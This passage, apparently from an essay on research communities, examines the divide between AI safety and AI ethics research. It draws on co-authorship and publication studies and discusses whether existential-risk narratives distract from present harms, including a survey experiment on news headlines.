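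That last figure slightly understates interest in catastrophe. Another 113 papers were about scalable oversight, which many people study because they expect machines to outgrow human supervision, and researchers often publish work on extreme risks outside conferences. Still, few conference papers address the subject that dominated the headlines. Either researchers ignored the headlines or the headlines drove them towards safer subjects, and we can't tell which from a count of papers.

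The concrete problems also had gaps. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five with real cases and looked for what the framework didn't adequately address in each. Amodei and colleagues had sorted accidents by where the technical design process went wrong, which makes it easy to overlook the organisation that bought the system and the people it affects. Researchers in AI ethics were studying those organisations and people.

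### Two fields

The boundary between AI safety and AI ethics is partly a matter of convention. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) defines an accident as a case where designers had a task in mind but their system produced harmful and unexpected results. A hiring program that unintentionally marks women down fits that definition. Yet the paper lists fairness as a related problem, alongside privacy, security and transparency. Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on those problems and expected a "fruitful intersection" with their own.

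The two groups overlapped little. *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship, found that 83.1% of collaborations were within a single group. Random pairing between two groups of similar size would give about 50%.

But part of that gap comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller labelled each paper by whether it matched safety keywords, ethics keywords or both, and then labelled each author by their papers. Someone counts as a pure safety author only if none of their papers matched an ethics keyword. Two people who write a paper together both inherit its label, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have a joint paper in the data. The result depends heavily on how one treats the remaining "mixed" authors, who make up 51% of the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

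Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks in which they had randomly shuffled the labels. This doesn't remove the problem, because shuffling also breaks the connection between a paper and its authors' labels. The comparison does help interpret another of their findings, that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link the two sides, but the figure is still 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most of the concentration therefore has nothing to do with safety or ethics and arises because a few people write a great many papers.

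Silva and Oduro's data suggest that the fields differ less in where they publish than in what they accept as evidence. Almost all safety papers (97.1%) and about two-thirds of ethics papers (65.8%) appear at the same machine learning and language conferences. But their contents are very different:

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
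| Draw on systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Silva and Oduro instructed their models to count most work on social bias as ethics, so the last row partly reflects their definitions, as they acknowledge for research on race. They therefore recorded the vocabulary of each abstract separately. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others examined harm caused by safety measures, such as toxic-language filters that work badly for speakers of African American English.

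Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) give a more hopeful picture in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found shared concerns about unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. They also used a program to represent the meaning of each abstract as a list of numbers, and found that safety papers were becoming more like the average ethics paper. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike.

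None of these studies can show whether the coverage of 2014 caused the division. Roytburg and Miller's data and Silva and Oduro's both begin in 2020, and the ethics conferences that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used date from 2018. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) explains the division by the fields' different origins. Both took shape from the mid-2010s, but safety began with Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments and with attempts to express human intentions mathematically, whereas ethics grew out of studies of systems that were already hurting people. Researchers with such different training and evidence would probably have divided even without the coverage.

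The press may have made the division worse by presenting AI risk as a quarrel. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how hasty blog posts and exchanges on social media harden the division and alienate newcomers, and quarrels in newspapers could plausibly do the same. FLI's 2015 letter had worked against the division, since its research priorities put law, ethics and long-term safety in one document.

### The charge of distraction

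Calo's complaint about attention has grown into a wider charge, that talk of distant catastrophe comes at the expense of people AI is harming now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces this charge to a 2016 article in *Nature* that Calo wrote with Kate Crawford. By 2023 *Nature*'s editors were making it too. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, quotes their demand that people "[s]top talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

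The critics' argument is strongest if money is as limited as officials' time. For people who take extinction seriously, it can outweigh every smaller harm. Silva and Oduro quote Tegmark saying in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Vivid stories add to the effect. One participant in the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that thought experiments about advanced AI are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make the risks they describe the greatest ones.

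The critics can also point to the safety frameworks in which leading AI companies state what would make them hold back a model. Silva and Oduro found that these concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover it. A model could therefore systematically disadvantage Black applicants for housing without triggering the safeguards that would apply if it helped someone make a pathogen.

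Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) add examples from politics. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. A Californian bill on catastrophic risk, which an AI safety organisation helped to draft, reached the governor, who vetoed it. These examples show that the warnings reached governments, but not that they displaced anything else. The Californian bill would also have burdened the industry, since it would have introduced mandatory testing and legal liability for large technology companies.

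### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi tested one version of the charge. In three online experiments in 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms, another about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely it was to do it and how much that would matter.

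The existential headlines worked as one would expect, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the critics were right about the public, the same headlines should have lowered concern about present harms. The table gives the change compared with the control group:

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
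|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six results fits the critics' claim. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of them were false, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce three or four apparent findings by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop of 0.42 just missed significance (p = 0.051), and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. Of the results in the table, only the rise of 0.18 remained significant. People in every group also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

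This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It doesn't settle the charge, because people can rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them, as a funder with a limited budget must. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor approximation of years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also interprets the result as evidence about individuals that leaves open the effects on funding and regulation.

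### What happened to work on present harms

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical reply to the critics, considers separately whether talk of existential risk causes hype and investment, and whether hype and investment would then distract from present harms. It suggests that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that the investment led to the talk of risk. It concedes that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of extinction gave them their influence.

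Others deny that the two concerns compete. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does now can make other catastrophes more likely. For example, a society in which nobody trusts the news may respond badly to a pandemic. This gives someone worried about extinction a reason to care about misinformation. It gives them less reason to care about a woman whom a biased program has turned down for a job, since her case may have no bearing on humanity's survival.

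The best available numbers, again from Silva and Oduro, suggest that safety did not draw researchers away from ethics overall. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share of all papers stayed between 5% and 7%. But at the machine learning and language conferences, where most AI researchers publish, their share fell to 4.2% in 2025, when safety's reached 6.4%. Nobody knows how fast ethics research would have grown if safety had remained a small subject, and money and attention can affect more than the number of papers.

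Even if the critics are right about institutions, their strongest examples date from 2023 and later. The connection with 2014 is mainly that some of the same people and organisations were involved. Tegmark was still giving interviews, and FLI, which had distributed Musk's money in 2015, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training AI systems. In its letter, FLI asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization".
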